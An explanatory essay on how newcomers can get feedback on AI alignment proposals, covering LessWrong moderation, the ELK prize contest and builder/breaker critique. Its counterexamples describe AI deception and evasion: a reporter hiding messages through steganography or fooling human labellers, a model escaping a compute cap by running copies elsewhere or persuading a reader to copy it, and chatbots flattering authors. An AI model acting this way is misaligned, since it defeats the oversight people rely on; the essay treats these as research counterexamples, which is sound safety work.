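# Where newcomers can get feedback on their own AI alignment proposals

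## What newcomers ask for and the kinds of feedback they can get

AI alignment is the research field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Some of the research deals with today's chatbots, but much of it deals with future systems that may be more capable than the people who have to correct them. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines a full solution as building superintelligent AI agents, getting the main benefits from them and avoiding the bad forms of AI takeover. An alignment proposal is usually far more modest and suggests a method for some part of the problem. Some proposals come from newcomers, who have no job, publications or contacts in the field, though they may have achieved a lot elsewhere. Their first difficulty is finding someone competent to review their proposal.

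The obvious places to try are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites with shared administrators. LessWrong is a public forum and group blog that grew up around the study of rationality and now hosts a lot of discussion of AI. The Alignment Forum is narrower, and *In-person AI safety communities*, a list dated 30 March 2026 on the field directory AISafety.com, describes it as the main online hub for researchers. According to an undated notice that the Alignment Forum shows to non-members, their posts go up on LessWrong immediately, and reviewers decide within three days whether to admit them to the Alignment Forum as well, giving at least one sentence of explanation if they refuse. However, a first post doesn't always appear immediately. In July 2026, a new author's post waited for a LessWrong moderator's approval and did not get it.

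### Requests and the answers they drew

Some newcomers ask only where to send a proposal. Elliott, an amateur new to LessWrong, asked where amateurs should send alignment algorithms that ought to stay private. The post described no algorithm, and LessWrong rejected it.

Another newcomer, an American, did describe an idea, which was to penalise a model for using more computing power than it started with, because so many frightening stories about AI begin with a system escaping and adding hardware to itself. The newcomer asked someone at an alignment company where a beginner could discuss and test such ideas. That person recommended AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, and its Slack workspace, and also raised a few quick objections, starting with how anyone would enforce the limit on an AI much smarter than they are.

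That address no longer works. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry titled *AI Safety Support* that dates the organisation's closure to July 2023. Commenters under JJ Hepburn's *Shutting down AI Safety Support* (2023) attributed the closure to lack of money and remembered the organisation as friendly to people without close connections to the field's inner circles. Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals from December 2023 to June 2025, also closed for lack of money. AISafety.com's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, offers free calls with advisers to help callers contribute to AI safety, which sounds more like career advice than feedback on a proposal.

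The fullest recent record of a request for feedback is in *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026), one of LessWrong's recurring pages where anyone may post short comments. An independent researcher in Japan, with about fifty years of "structural thinking", asked for reactions to the outline of a post they were preparing. They claimed that vulnerabilities in programs, in natural language and in large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) all have the same structure. They also included a testable prediction about which flaws automated tools will miss.

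The first person to reply said that two of the central phrases made no sense. The researcher tried again in plain words, giving the example of two people who misunderstand each other about green apples because one means a variety and the other means unripe fruit. The idea was that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety rules, exploit the same kind of misunderstanding. The researcher was then told that the post, which Claude had translated from Japanese, read like AI writing and that LessWrong's filter would probably block it. A moderator rejected the post, and LessWrong later published a different, shorter one by the same researcher. Nobody in the exchange addressed whether the original claim was correct or new.

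Newcomers often want to know only whether their idea is old. Another poster on the thread, who had feared superintelligence for three years, asked whether an AI that maximises some quantity would devote resources to outlasting the heat death of the universe, and whether others had already covered the idea. In *Joseph Chu's Shortform*, Chu described a small simulation that he said was probably too simple, and asked whether the approach was worth pursuing or whether more competent people had already discarded it. Someone who knew of earlier work could quickly answer either question with a link, if they saw the post.

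### Screening, critique, mentoring and prize judging

"Feedback" covers at least four services. Screening is a decision to accept or reject a submission, with or without a reason. Critique is a specific reason why a proposal fails, is incomplete or repeats something others have tried. Mentoring is repeated feedback from a more experienced researcher as the work develops. In prize judging, a panel ranks entries and rewards the best.

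| | Who does the work | What the author receives | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A moderator, editor, admissions team or automatic filter | A yes or a no, sometimes with a reason | The submission missed the venue's bar; the idea itself may have played no part |
| Critique | Anyone who understands the proposal well enough to find a fault | A fault, a gap or a pointer to earlier work | Usually just silence, because nobody took the time |
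| Mentoring | An experienced researcher, over weeks or months | Comments that follow the work as it changes | The mentor had no room, or chose someone else |
| Prize judging | Judges who compare entries | Money and recognition for winners, often nothing for the rest | Other entries ranked higher |

Someone who followed one alignment prize over several rounds came to feel that entering was hardly worth the effort, since the money mostly went to established people who would have done the work anyway. Prizes still look attractive to outsiders because they seem to offer expert attention.

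A rejection with a one-line reason is harder to classify, because a specific reason can look like critique. In *An unconventional approach to AI alignment*, a friend of Michael Zibulevsky, a Technion professor who works on optimisation, asked experts for a brief verdict on an alignment idea that Zibulevsky had been refining for years outside his main work. LessWrong automatically rejected the post, citing a rule against text that an LLM had generated, co-written or edited. This was screening, because the friend could fully meet the objection by writing the appeal afresh, without changing the idea. The Alignment Forum's one-sentence explanations could be either screening or critique. "Off topic" is screening, while a sentence naming a case in which the method fails would be critique.

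The friend made an odd request for a concise judgment on whether to take the direction further or set it aside, which amounts to screening by an expert. A bare "no" might have saved Zibulevsky some time, but it would not have identified a fault to fix. The post mentioned George Green, the self-taught miller whose mathematics became basic to physics, but did not explain the idea. It linked to a long article that an expert would have had to read before saying anything useful.

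### Why critique is scarce

Reading a proposal takes a lot of time and effort, even for someone who wants to help. One organiser of AI safety research programmes read a draft by a little-known researcher who argued for a frightening conclusion about the safety of advanced AI. The organiser disliked the ambiguous prose and the author's confidence, but thought some of the points were profound. Even so, the organiser kept putting off further work on it until a mutual contact, which most newcomers lack, pressed for a summary of the arguments.

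Most proposals fail, so a reader who spends an afternoon on a stranger's twenty-page proposal will probably find a flaw and then have to explain it. In an older science the explanation can be short. A biologist, for example, can refer a creationist to a textbook. But alignment researchers share few assumptions, and respected people in the field regard one another's approaches as hopeless, so a critic who wants to persuade the author may have to justify their basic assumptions first.

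Critics may also have little incentive to review newcomers' proposals. One LessWrong author used to post proposals there, sometimes leaving out a known flaw and its fix to tempt critics, but found that people seldom responded with criticism. The author's theory is that solving alignment would bring enormous status, while refuting yet another bad proposal mostly annoys the person who made it. A reader with a background in computer security objected that finding flaws can be very well rewarded. The reader pointed to that profession's public leaderboards and bounties, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, who built much of his reputation by refuting other people's proposals. The objection shows that a field can reward critics if it tries to, but not that alignment rewards them for reviewing newcomers' work.

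The same author offered $1,000 on their profile page to anyone who changed their view. Nobody claimed it, but another user pointed out that people rarely look at profile pages. The author also recalled an email from a community organiser about a "desperate need for critical feedback", and others on the edge of the field describe much the same thing. In *Research without permission*, a newcomer describes posting essays on Substack in the hope of feedback and getting encouragement from readers who never challenged a premise. A participant in *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not 2* had almost stopped writing on LessWrong because anonymous downvotes, which give no reason, sank articles that had taken days to write. All these accounts come from disappointed authors, and we can learn little from them about how good the proposals were.

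### Ideas that may be unsafe to publish

The need to keep the algorithm private further complicated Elliott's question. The worry is that an idea meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful, which researchers call an advance in capabilities.

One LessWrong author argues that people should keep nearly all their ideas to themselves. The author's reasoning is that far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into aligning it, so an insight useful to both camps will mostly help the builders, and hardly any insight is useful for alignment alone. The author adds that labelling an idea as dangerous only draws attention to it, and that sharing an idea that is probably minor still does some harm. The author knew of no infrastructure for sharing such work privately.

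Alignment researchers who replied thought this greatly overrated ideas. They argued that it is hard to think of something that advances capabilities much, and harder to get anyone to act on it. Everyone in the field already has more suggestions than they can try, so the valuable knowledge is which ones work, and people ignore suggestions that don't have experiments or a respected name behind them. Outsiders also tend to overestimate how new an insight is, because so much of the leading laboratories' work is secret. Someone too frightened to investigate their insight may never find out whether it is new. One of these researchers made an exception for a person who has confirmed a discovery in small experiments, such as a simple trick that speeds up training.

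That exception seems to me the most important point, and it favours openness for most newcomers, who have an untested idea and no experimental result. Secrecy makes it harder for them to get feedback. On the summer 2026 thread, a seventeen-year-old described years of thinking about advanced AI but removed the research direction as unfit for public view, so readers had nothing to criticise.

Newcomers can also seek feedback without publishing the details of their idea. One LessWrong user had an idea for making current AI systems interact with the world in a more humanlike way. The user suspected that it might advance capabilities, but thought it just as likely that specialists had tried it and found nothing interesting. They considered posting it, telling a friend closer to AI research, emailing a research institute, asking Claude, spending a week or more devising tests, forgetting it, or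 doing something else. One commenter said testing would be best but was a lot to ask for such a speculative idea. The commenter suggested that the user could otherwise leave the public question up, without details, and see whether a trustworthy scientist wrote privately. The commenter also warned that a single friend cannot know the whole field and that explaining the idea to them could be surprisingly hard. The user eventually told a friend and then dropped the idea.

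In *Hypothetical what would you do*, another user imagined having a more transparent and steerable design that would be useful now but would fail for superintelligent systems and might bring them closer. The advice was to drop the idea if its author really understood why it could not serve even as a step towards something better, but to talk to some safety researchers before concluding that. The user admitted to not knowing for sure. Private contact is therefore useful even for ideas that are later dropped, and a knowledgeable LessWrong writer who is not especially busy may be better to message than someone famous.

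### AISafety.info's standard answer

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers and separate from AISafety.com, has a page titled *What should I do with my machine learning research idea for AI alignment?* The page suggests first searching the Alignment Forum and collections of papers and ideas to see whether the proposal already exists. If it does, the newcomer may have something to add for those already working on it. If it doesn't, the page suggests writing it down and showing it to trusted people or sharing it on the AI Alignment Slack.

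Much of the criticism is then supposed to come from peers. AISafety.info suggests that newcomers find people with similar interests and swap feedback, each taking the time to understand the other's research. Swapping lets them get feedback despite the shortage of experts, but two newcomers may share the same blind spots, and the site leaves it to the author to judge which comments are accurate. It also recommends meeting people at local groups, conferences and research camps, and finding a mentor if possible. AISafety.com's March 2026 list rates the Discord server of Rob Miles's YouTube channel as very active. People there discuss AI safety and the content of AISafety.info.

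Authors do the remaining work themselves. AISafety.info recommends looking for flaws in one's own proposal and using "Murphyjitsu", which means imagining that the plan has already failed and asking why. Authors should first test the assumptions most likely to make the project fail, because an early failure leaves more time for the next idea. *How to get rationalist feedback* adds a quick check for novelty, which is to ask a chatbot to write a post on the same idea. If the post contains everything the author meant to say, the idea may not be new enough. AISafety.info discusses funding last, for proposals that still seem worth pursuing after these steps.

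## Commonly reinvented ideas and how to test a proposal before asking

AISafety.info advises searching for earlier versions of an idea, which is easier with a list of the ideas people most often reinvent. Alignment researcher John Wentworth gave one in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He names the ideas without arguing against them, but the standard objections are short.

### The usual first ideas

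The most commonly reinvented idea is to train an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret the inner workings of another model, point out problems in its plans or help people design an aligned successor. Wentworth guessed in a post that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest some version of this first, but labelled the post subjective and tentative. The post also predates ChatGPT, so the mix of newcomers has probably changed.

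The objection is that the helper may be misaligned too. People who can't check a powerful system's work may also be unable to check the helper's opinion of it, and a helper weak enough to trust may miss what the stronger system is doing. *Alignment MVP* partly answers this by proposing to aim only for a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger ones. It argues that such a system needn't be smarter than the best human experts, since machines have other advantages, such as speed. By 2025 this was one of the field's main strategies, so a newcomer who reinvents it isn't necessarily wrong. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists automated alignment research alongside a global pause as a milestone to aim for, and introduces another essay that urges people to try extremely hard to use AI labour for safety.

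People less familiar with the field's arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback. Raters score the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers already train chatbots this way. But a rating depends on how good the output looks to the rater, so a capable system can get a high rating by making a bad result look good.

The same group often suggests fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Most engineering works like this, but it requires that engineers can notice and survive the failures. *AI Risk Intro 2* points out that failing to align an AI on the first try might be fatal. A system that behaved well only during tests would also pass all of them.

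Newcomers who like theory or have a background in older kinds of AI tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from their behavior. In the cooperative version, the machine's goal is to satisfy the person's goal, which only the person knows at first, so the machine has a reason to watch and ask. But people make mistakes, so the machine can't infer their goals without some theory of human error. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Wentworth's own first bad idea, in notes from about 2016, was a variant of the cooperative version.

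The commenter evhub objected to calling the AI-helper ideas bad, writing that they were reasonable directions but "entire research topics unto themselves" and not ideas for solving alignment. "Train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans", for example, is a topic. It doesn't specify what examples the critic learns from, what it is rewarded for, who decides when it disagrees with the planner, or why the two systems wouldn't have the same blind spots. Until a proposal answers such questions, a reader can't find the fault in it and can only reply that people are working on it. Nicholas Kross, another commenter, described learning this at a conference, where someone played the part of Wentworth and criticised Kross's ideas. The ideas turned out to be topics, and Kross went on to study the underlying problems.

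### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Better evidence that people converge on the same ideas comes from a contest that the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation, ran in early 2022. The contest was about a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with a diamond in a vault.

An AI protects the diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video people would judge to be good. Those actions might include replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The part of the AI that makes the predictions must have represented the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The owners therefore want to add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such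 as whether the diamond is still there.

The owners can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the people who label the training examples make a mistake, training will even favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. This is a more precise version of the objection to human feedback.

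Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited training methods that would produce the honest reporter. An entry could qualify for $5,000 without solving the problem if the organisers needed a new counterexample to break it, and the top prize was $50,000. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers, but they had already considered most of the approaches and said they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. About 90% of the entries fell into a handful of families, grouped by the counterexamples that defeat them.

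The most popular family of prize-winning proposals required the reporter to be useful to another AI, on the reasoning that honest answers carry a lot of information in a simple form. The designer would train a second AI to do some task with the reporter's answers, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when its answers helped.

The first counterexample was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter could give false answers but phrase each in one of two ways, so that the pattern of phrasings passed the useful information to the second AI. Entries that failed against this counterexample earned only an honourable mention.

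Many entrants had foreseen this. They removed the reporter's choice of phrasing, for example by allowing only a few possible answers to each question, and required all the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make each one up separately. The organisers then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter describes an entire imaginary world that fits the video and hides its message in details the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Banning questions about the moon wouldn't be enough, because wherever tampering is plausible, many relevant details remain open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera at all. The organisers weren't sure that a reporter could construct such a world efficiently. They paid for these entries because breaking them required an extra assumption about the world.

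The results list fifteen individuals and a team of three under this one family. Not all were newcomers. They include Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, as well as Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, whom Christiano and colleagues had thanked for discussions of the original report. The contest shows that people who work on the same well-defined problem find the same solutions, whatever their experience, but it is weaker evidence of what newcomers would propose unprompted. Newcomers could still do well. One winner, who commented on LessWrong under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, had been on the site for about a month.

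Entrants could also get critique, which is unusual for a contest. The organisers offered to answer basic questions in public and, if they had time, to tell anyone who sent an outline whether it was on track. They warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. One entrant spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if the entrant had been eligible.

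### Playing builder and breaker

The contest's rules were based on how Christiano and colleagues do research, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation where it might fail, the builder explains how the AI ought to behave there, and the breaker describes a bad behaviour that the same training could produce instead. The builder then revises the method. The breaker's situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, and only the details that affect the method matter.

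The Alignment Research Center recommends that, as a general strategy, the breaker assume you get what you train for. If the method penalises some quantity, the breaker imagines a model that does whatever makes that quantity smallest.

Anyone can play both sides alone. Here are three invented rounds on the newcomer's proposal to penalise a model for using more computing power than it started with.

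The builder first makes the proposal specific by saying that, during training, the model loses reward for every processor beyond its starting allotment that the data centre's log shows it using. The breaker then imagines a model that keeps the logged number low by opening an account with another company and running copies of itself there. The log doesn't include the other company's processors, so the penalty is zero.

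In the second round, the builder penalises all the computation that the model's actions cause, on any machine. The breaker asks what happens when the model writes a program that becomes popular. If the penalty includes the computation of everyone who runs it, the model is punished for being useful, and training will favour a model that does very little. If the penalty excludes that computation, the model can hide its own calculations in programs that other people run.

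In the third round, the builder drops the penalty and seals the model in a machine with fixed hardware that can only output text for people to read. The breaker responds with a scenario in which the model finds a more efficient way to do its calculations, becomes far more capable on the same chips, and then persuades a reader to copy it elsewhere.

The third counterexample is the most damaging because it undermines the proposal's main assumption, that an AI becomes dangerous by adding hardware. The cap may still be a sensible precaution, but the builder can no longer present it as a solution. They could instead take a critic a smaller question that people can test on current systems, such as how reliably software can detect a model that starts jobs outside its allotment. The person at the alignment company who answered the real newcomer also raised a difficulty that would remain even if the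 AI obeyed the cap. Too low a limit would make the AI uncompetitive, so others would build one without a limit, while too high a limit would guarantee nothing. Somebody would have to work out the right amount for every task.

Wentworth thinks that looking for problems in their own plans greatly shortens the time newcomers take to do useful work, which he estimated at about five years from very limited data. He suggests having a second or third approach ready, because people give up an idea more easily when they have another. He also prefers that people play with peers, and gives the people he mentors little direct feedback on their ideas so that they don't get used to deferring to him. Radford Neal, a commenter, had worried about this deference. A newcomer who has learned to accept a mentor's objections is unlikely to notice when the standard objection to an idea is wrong, and might find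 it easier to question an objection in a paper.

### Whether a counterexample should end an idea

A method that rewards people for finding failures may discard ideas that would have worked. The commenter moridinamael made this complaint under Wentworth's post, arguing that people reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, the field will end up with many undeveloped proposals, each abandoned when somebody thought of a way it could fail.

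Wentworth answered that advanced AI will certainly bring surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. A counterexample matters because it represents a class of failures, but newcomers often reply that the particular failure is unlikely, without asking what other failures it implies. He added that people call an idea untested even when there is plenty of evidence about close equivalents, though not from an official experiment.

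Quintin Pope, another commenter, was unconvinced. He thought that such things are very hard to reason about correctly without experiments, and that the field's reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong. He gave the example of rewarding an AI for making you smile. He agreed that this is a terrible idea that probably fails, but said nobody had clearly explained the mechanism by which it must fail. Wentworth replied that nobody will prove anything beyond doubt in such a young field, and that most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work, with perhaps one or two continuing in case the rest are wrong.

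By this point Wentworth was defending a weaker claim. A funder or a busy researcher may reasonably move on from an idea that is "unlikely to work", but that doesn't mean the idea can't work, and Pope's point about experiments still stands. Wentworth's remark about classes of failure is more useful to an author, who can ask whether a small repair would remove the problem. In the first invented round, adding another company's servers to the log would not help, because the model could use a different company. Moving the moon out of bounds in the contest failed for a similar reason. If a small repair works, the author has learned something and can carry on.

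The standard for judging a proposal also depends on the purpose. The contest's organisers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one possible failure was enough to reject a proposal. A participant later argued that ranking proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster would be more natural. A proposal that fails the organisers' test could still rank well this way, so its author should tell critics whether they are claiming that it works in the worst case or that it makes disaster less likely.

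### Using an LLM as a critic

An LLM can comment on any proposal within minutes, but it may also be why the author is so confident. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, which eggsyntax posted on LessWrong in September 2025, is for people who have developed an idea with a chatbot that tells them it is important. It gives three steps for checking the idea.

The first is to get a second opinion from a leading model that knows nothing about the earlier conversations, with memory and personalisation off. The author decides how much weight to give the answer before reading it. The suggested prompt asks for a summary, then a judgment of whether the project is scientifically valid and new and whether its mathematics is correct. It doesn't mention that the person asking is the author, since models often respond to that with validation. The post warns against taking a critical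 answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably find reasons to dismiss it.

In the second step, the author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could prove it false, publicly registers the prediction and runs the experiment. In the third step, they write the shortest and clearest version they can, link to the data and the LLM's evaluation, and ask people for comments.

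The main objection in the comments on the post came from Charlie Steiner, who thought the second step set an unrealistic standard because scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, explain existing results and leave experiments to others. Steiner thought it fairer to ask whether an author knows the state of the art and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but feared that people fooled by a chatbot would think any exception applied to them. The objection is serious for alignment because the contest's winning entries were arguments about imagined systems, and hardly any could have passed the second step. An author with that kind of proposal can use the builder/breaker method instead of the experiment.

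It is unclear how far to trust the first step. One commenter tried the prompt on their own essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan, which they considered crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. GPT-5 Thinking's response was more reserved but still rated the essay's validity moderate to high. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty and named a counterexample, the naked mole rat, which resists cancer and lives exceptionally long. The commenter thought this response was closest to their own view. Eggsyntax, who had by then tried the prompt on more cases, planned to stop recommending Gemini because its responses too easily became flattering.

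The framing of the request also mattered. Another text in the discussion was about 200 kilobytes long, and its owner called it AI slop and hadn't read the final version. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays, but it was judged to be crank work when the prompt was about filtering out spam from cranks. Several people got franker criticism by presenting their work as someone else's, including one who implied that they were assessing another person's grant application.

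These are anecdotes about 2025 models, and none of the texts was an alignment proposal, so they can't show how well a current model would criticise one. But if a change of framing can reverse a model's verdict, that verdict is weak evidence, whether favourable or not. A specific objection is more useful because the author can check it, so it makes sense to ask the LLM for a situation in which the method fails and ignore any grade it offers.

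A commenter suggested checking novelty by asking a model to search for earlier work, because a search that finds nothing is better evidence than a "yes" when asked whether the idea is new. The author then has to open each source the model cites, since the model may have invented it. Meiklejohn, in *Science at LLM Speed*, describes how the organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejected every 2026 submission in which they confirmed an invented reference. Their screening software had also flagged some real papers as fakes, so a second automatic check can't replace opening the sources. Authors who use an LLM to search should still write the post themselves, because LessWrong has a rule against LLM-written text.

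### Choosing a smaller target

*Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website active around 2016, recommends working on a single subproblem. An author with a broad new approach could show exactly how it handles one subproblem. The contribution should be stated precisely enough that, if it is wrong, somebody could "shoot it down today" without waiting twenty years to see what happens.

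One commenter found the page condescending, especially towards machine-learning researchers new to the subject, and doubted its main recommendation. The commenter argued that some serious approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning, look like attempts to solve everything at once, and that their parts don't match the subproblems the field happens to recognise. As an example, the commenter imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things robots might do wrong, and that responds to a long research agenda by suggesting starting with how to stop robots from injuring people. The page's author accepted that the tone was a problem and made some edits, but still wanted a way to deal with people who think they have solved alignment in fifteen seconds.

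Arbital's other suggestion, to find a clear flaw in a proposal that people are already discussing, avoids this difficulty. Most alignment proposals fail, so a newcomer who tries to show that an existing proposal is broken is more likely to be right than one who tries to show that their own works. When the commenter asked for a proposal to attack, the reply was utility indifference, an attempt to design an AI that has no preference about whether people switch it off.

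## Getting comments on public forums and chat channels

LessWrong's moderators check every new user's first post or comment before anyone else can reply to it. The first response to a newcomer's proposal may therefore be a rejection from a moderator who has read only the opening.

### What happens to a first post

Moderators used to either publish a weak first post and let users vote it down, which wasted many people's time, or block it, which kept others from seeing the moderators' mistakes. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a 2023 announcement, describes a compromise in which moderators still block posts, but anyone can read the rejected ones in the site's public moderation log, usually with the reason. It argues that this should make newcomers less afraid to post, because a message from a moderator is easier to take than downvotes from a crowd. It also advises against starting with a post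 thousands of words long.

When moderators reject a post, they choose from standard reasons and sometimes add their own message. The reason most relevant to a newcomer with an alignment proposal is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content". To avoid it, a post needs good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence or a clear connection to earlier discussion. Ignoring earlier discussion is also a separate reason for rejection. Moderators reject other posts because the opening doesn't explain what the post is for, because the reasoning is muddled (for example, the author misunderstands how LLMs work), or because the author has copied an article from a personal blog without adapting it for LessWrong. They are also wary of fiction from new users, since they can't judge a story from its first few paragraphs.

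An author who disagrees with the moderators can message them, raise the matter in an open thread or write a post about moderation policy. Messaging is the most practical option for a newcomer, because their next post would probably go through the same review. The notice for suspected LLM text tells authors who wrote their own post to contact the moderators and convince them that they are a real person. Even then, the moderators may not publish the post.

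### Why posts about AI face a higher bar

*New User's Guide to LessWrong* says that many people now come to the site because of AI, and that the moderators set particularly high standards for newcomers' AI posts to protect the quality of discussion. A message shown to new users compares a first post to a university application. One user objected that this comparison would make people spend too long polishing their posts or give up on good ideas. A moderator shared the worry that the most conscientious newcomers, who may also write the best posts, would be the ones to delay.

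The other reason is the moderators' workload. In spring 2023, they were rejecting a few new posts a day. In late 2025, one moderator said they were getting about a dozen a day that were obviously written by AI, and linked to twelve from the previous twelve hours. The team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these posts, or roughly a minute each. The moderator said that finding the few with some merit would take many hours.

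Because each post gets so little time, its opening matters a great deal. One moderator asked new authors to make clear in about three sentences who the post is for and what its main point is, and to mention the best evidence if they can. A recent rejection notice similarly recommends a short post built around the strongest argument instead of a comprehensive essay, while acknowledging that academics are used to the opposite.

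### The rules on LLM text

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, adopted in March 2025, allowed people to use an LLM as a writing assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They could also put raw LLM text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

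The moderators replaced most of this in March 2026 with *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They admitted that the rule about style had in practice banned LLM writing, and that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. The new rule requires authors to put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. This covers text written by an LLM and text written by a person but substantially edited by an LLM. A footnote defines "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it". Authors may use an LLM to find facts and develop arguments without marking the result, provided they write it up in their own words.

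The moderators' main argument is that readers treat a post as evidence of what its author believes. A reader who asks why the author is so confident of something isn't helped by hearing that an LLM wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident at all. Even LLM edits that seem light can change a claim by adding a qualifier or swapping a word, and authors often don't notice.

Newcomers can't rely on the marked blocks. A note that still stood above the 2025 policy in August 2026 forbids first-time writers to use any AI text in their submissions. The March update is slightly softer. It describes "closer to a zero-LLM policy" for them and says a first post consisting largely of marked blocks is unlikely to be accepted. It does allow people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and have an LLM translate the text word for word, with no rewriting.

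The researcher in Japan whose post LessWrong rejected in July 2026 had classified it as a translation, but later explained that an AI had condensed their long reflections into drafts, which they then revised. The AI did much more than translate, and a newcomer in the same position would do better to write a short original text themselves.

Software does much of the screening by scoring posts for signs of LLM writing and automatically rejecting those above a threshold. In March 2026, the moderators lowered the threshold and began applying it to established users too. One user searched the moderation log and found that moderators had made only about a dozen rejections for LLM writing by hand in six months, far fewer than the software had made automatically.

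The EA Forum is more permissive about LLM writing. It used to ask authors to disclose it, but some people disclosed harmless uses, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since 3 July 2026, the forum has used a detector called Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get, and can dispute the result. A newcomer who relied on an LLM therefore has a better chance of publishing there, although some users say they probably wouldn't read a post that was half written by an LLM.

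### Complaints about gatekeeping

*Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive* recounts a rejected author's attempts to publish a proposed measure of alignment on LessWrong. By this account, the first version was too simple, so the author added detail, which made it too complex. A moderator eventually mentioned a policy of "not reading it in enough detail to make the call" and did not expect to approve any version as a first post. The author emailed the team, got no answer, tried an open thread and was banned. The author concluded that LessWrong was an echo chamber that shut out diverse opinions.

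The author then complained on the EA Forum, where a reader skimmed the rejected post and said that its thoughts were scattered and hard to follow, which made it hard to give feedback. The author thanked the reader and said they would have revised the post if they had heard this earlier. We have only one side of the story, but it suggests that the author needed a clear sentence about what was wrong more than a different audience.

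Other complaints are about unclear rules. One user said there was little warning of how the forum worked, and a moderator replied that every new user receives the guide as a direct message. In *A Letter to the Editor*, from March 2026, a new member described reading the rejections to learn what was unacceptable. They were surprised by how many cited real or suspected LLM writing, and worried about borderline cases. One person replied that nobody minds skilful use of AI, but another thought the new policy was about to end that tolerance.

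The moderators have conceded some of this. When a popular post by an established author contained a lot of LLM editing, one of them publicly called it a borderline case, partly to have an answer for rejected newcomers who pointed to it. But they have kept the basic policy. One moderator was very confident that the site would soon collapse under a looser rule unless it completely changed how it directs readers' attention.

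Another moderator doubted that everyone who submits a weak AI post should be encouraged to try again, because original research is hard and not everyone is suited to it. The moderator suggested spending about 16 hours reading background material and 4 hours making progress on one small question, then writing up the result. That wouldn't guarantee acceptance, but it would give a moderator enough to judge whether the person was likely to contribute.

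Moderators sometimes reject a proposal without working out whether it is any good, as critics say and the moderators themselves acknowledge. The 2023 announcement promised newcomers "quick feedback from the mod team", but a dozen AI-written posts arrive every day, so many newcomers will probably get a standard message at most.

### Reaching the Alignment Forum

In August 2026, the AI Alignment Forum still had a three-day review for non-members' posts and still said those posts would appear on LessWrong immediately. This conflicts with LessWrong's review of first posts, and neither site seems to explain which rule takes priority. LessWrong's review probably does, since it applies to all new users, so newcomers probably can't avoid it by posting through the Alignment Forum.

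Publishing on LessWrong first makes more sense than starting with the Alignment Forum. Votes and comments on LessWrong help the Forum's members decide which posts to promote to the Forum, and someone whose posts they promote regularly may be offered membership. Users have complained that the criteria for promotion are vague and that an author can do little except post and wait.

### Open threads, quick takes and older threads

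*New User's Guide to LessWrong* says the bar is much lower for comments in open threads and suggests asking there whether the site already has anything about an idea. Moderators still check a newcomer's first comment, but a short question is easier to approve than an essay.

Getting an answer is harder. By 7 August 2026, four people had raised their own ideas about AI risk or alignment in *Open Thread Summer 2026*, if we count the seventeen-year-old who removed the main idea. None had received a substantive reply. The researcher in Japan had received replies only about clarity and AI style. The other three had received no replies, including the person asking about heat death and a behaviour analyst who compared reward hacking, where an AI earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, with the unintended reinforcement that behaviour analysts deal with in their practice.

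This sample is tiny, and replies may have come later. Nobody had posted an alignment proposal in *Open Thread Autumn 2026* (2026) by 10 September, so it doesn't add to the count. But a non-programmer who asked there how to start using AI agents got several long answers, including step-by-step instructions for setting up a computer. People on these threads will spend time helping a stranger when they can answer from experience. Responding to an unfamiliar theory takes much more work, and its author may not have asked a question readers could answer.

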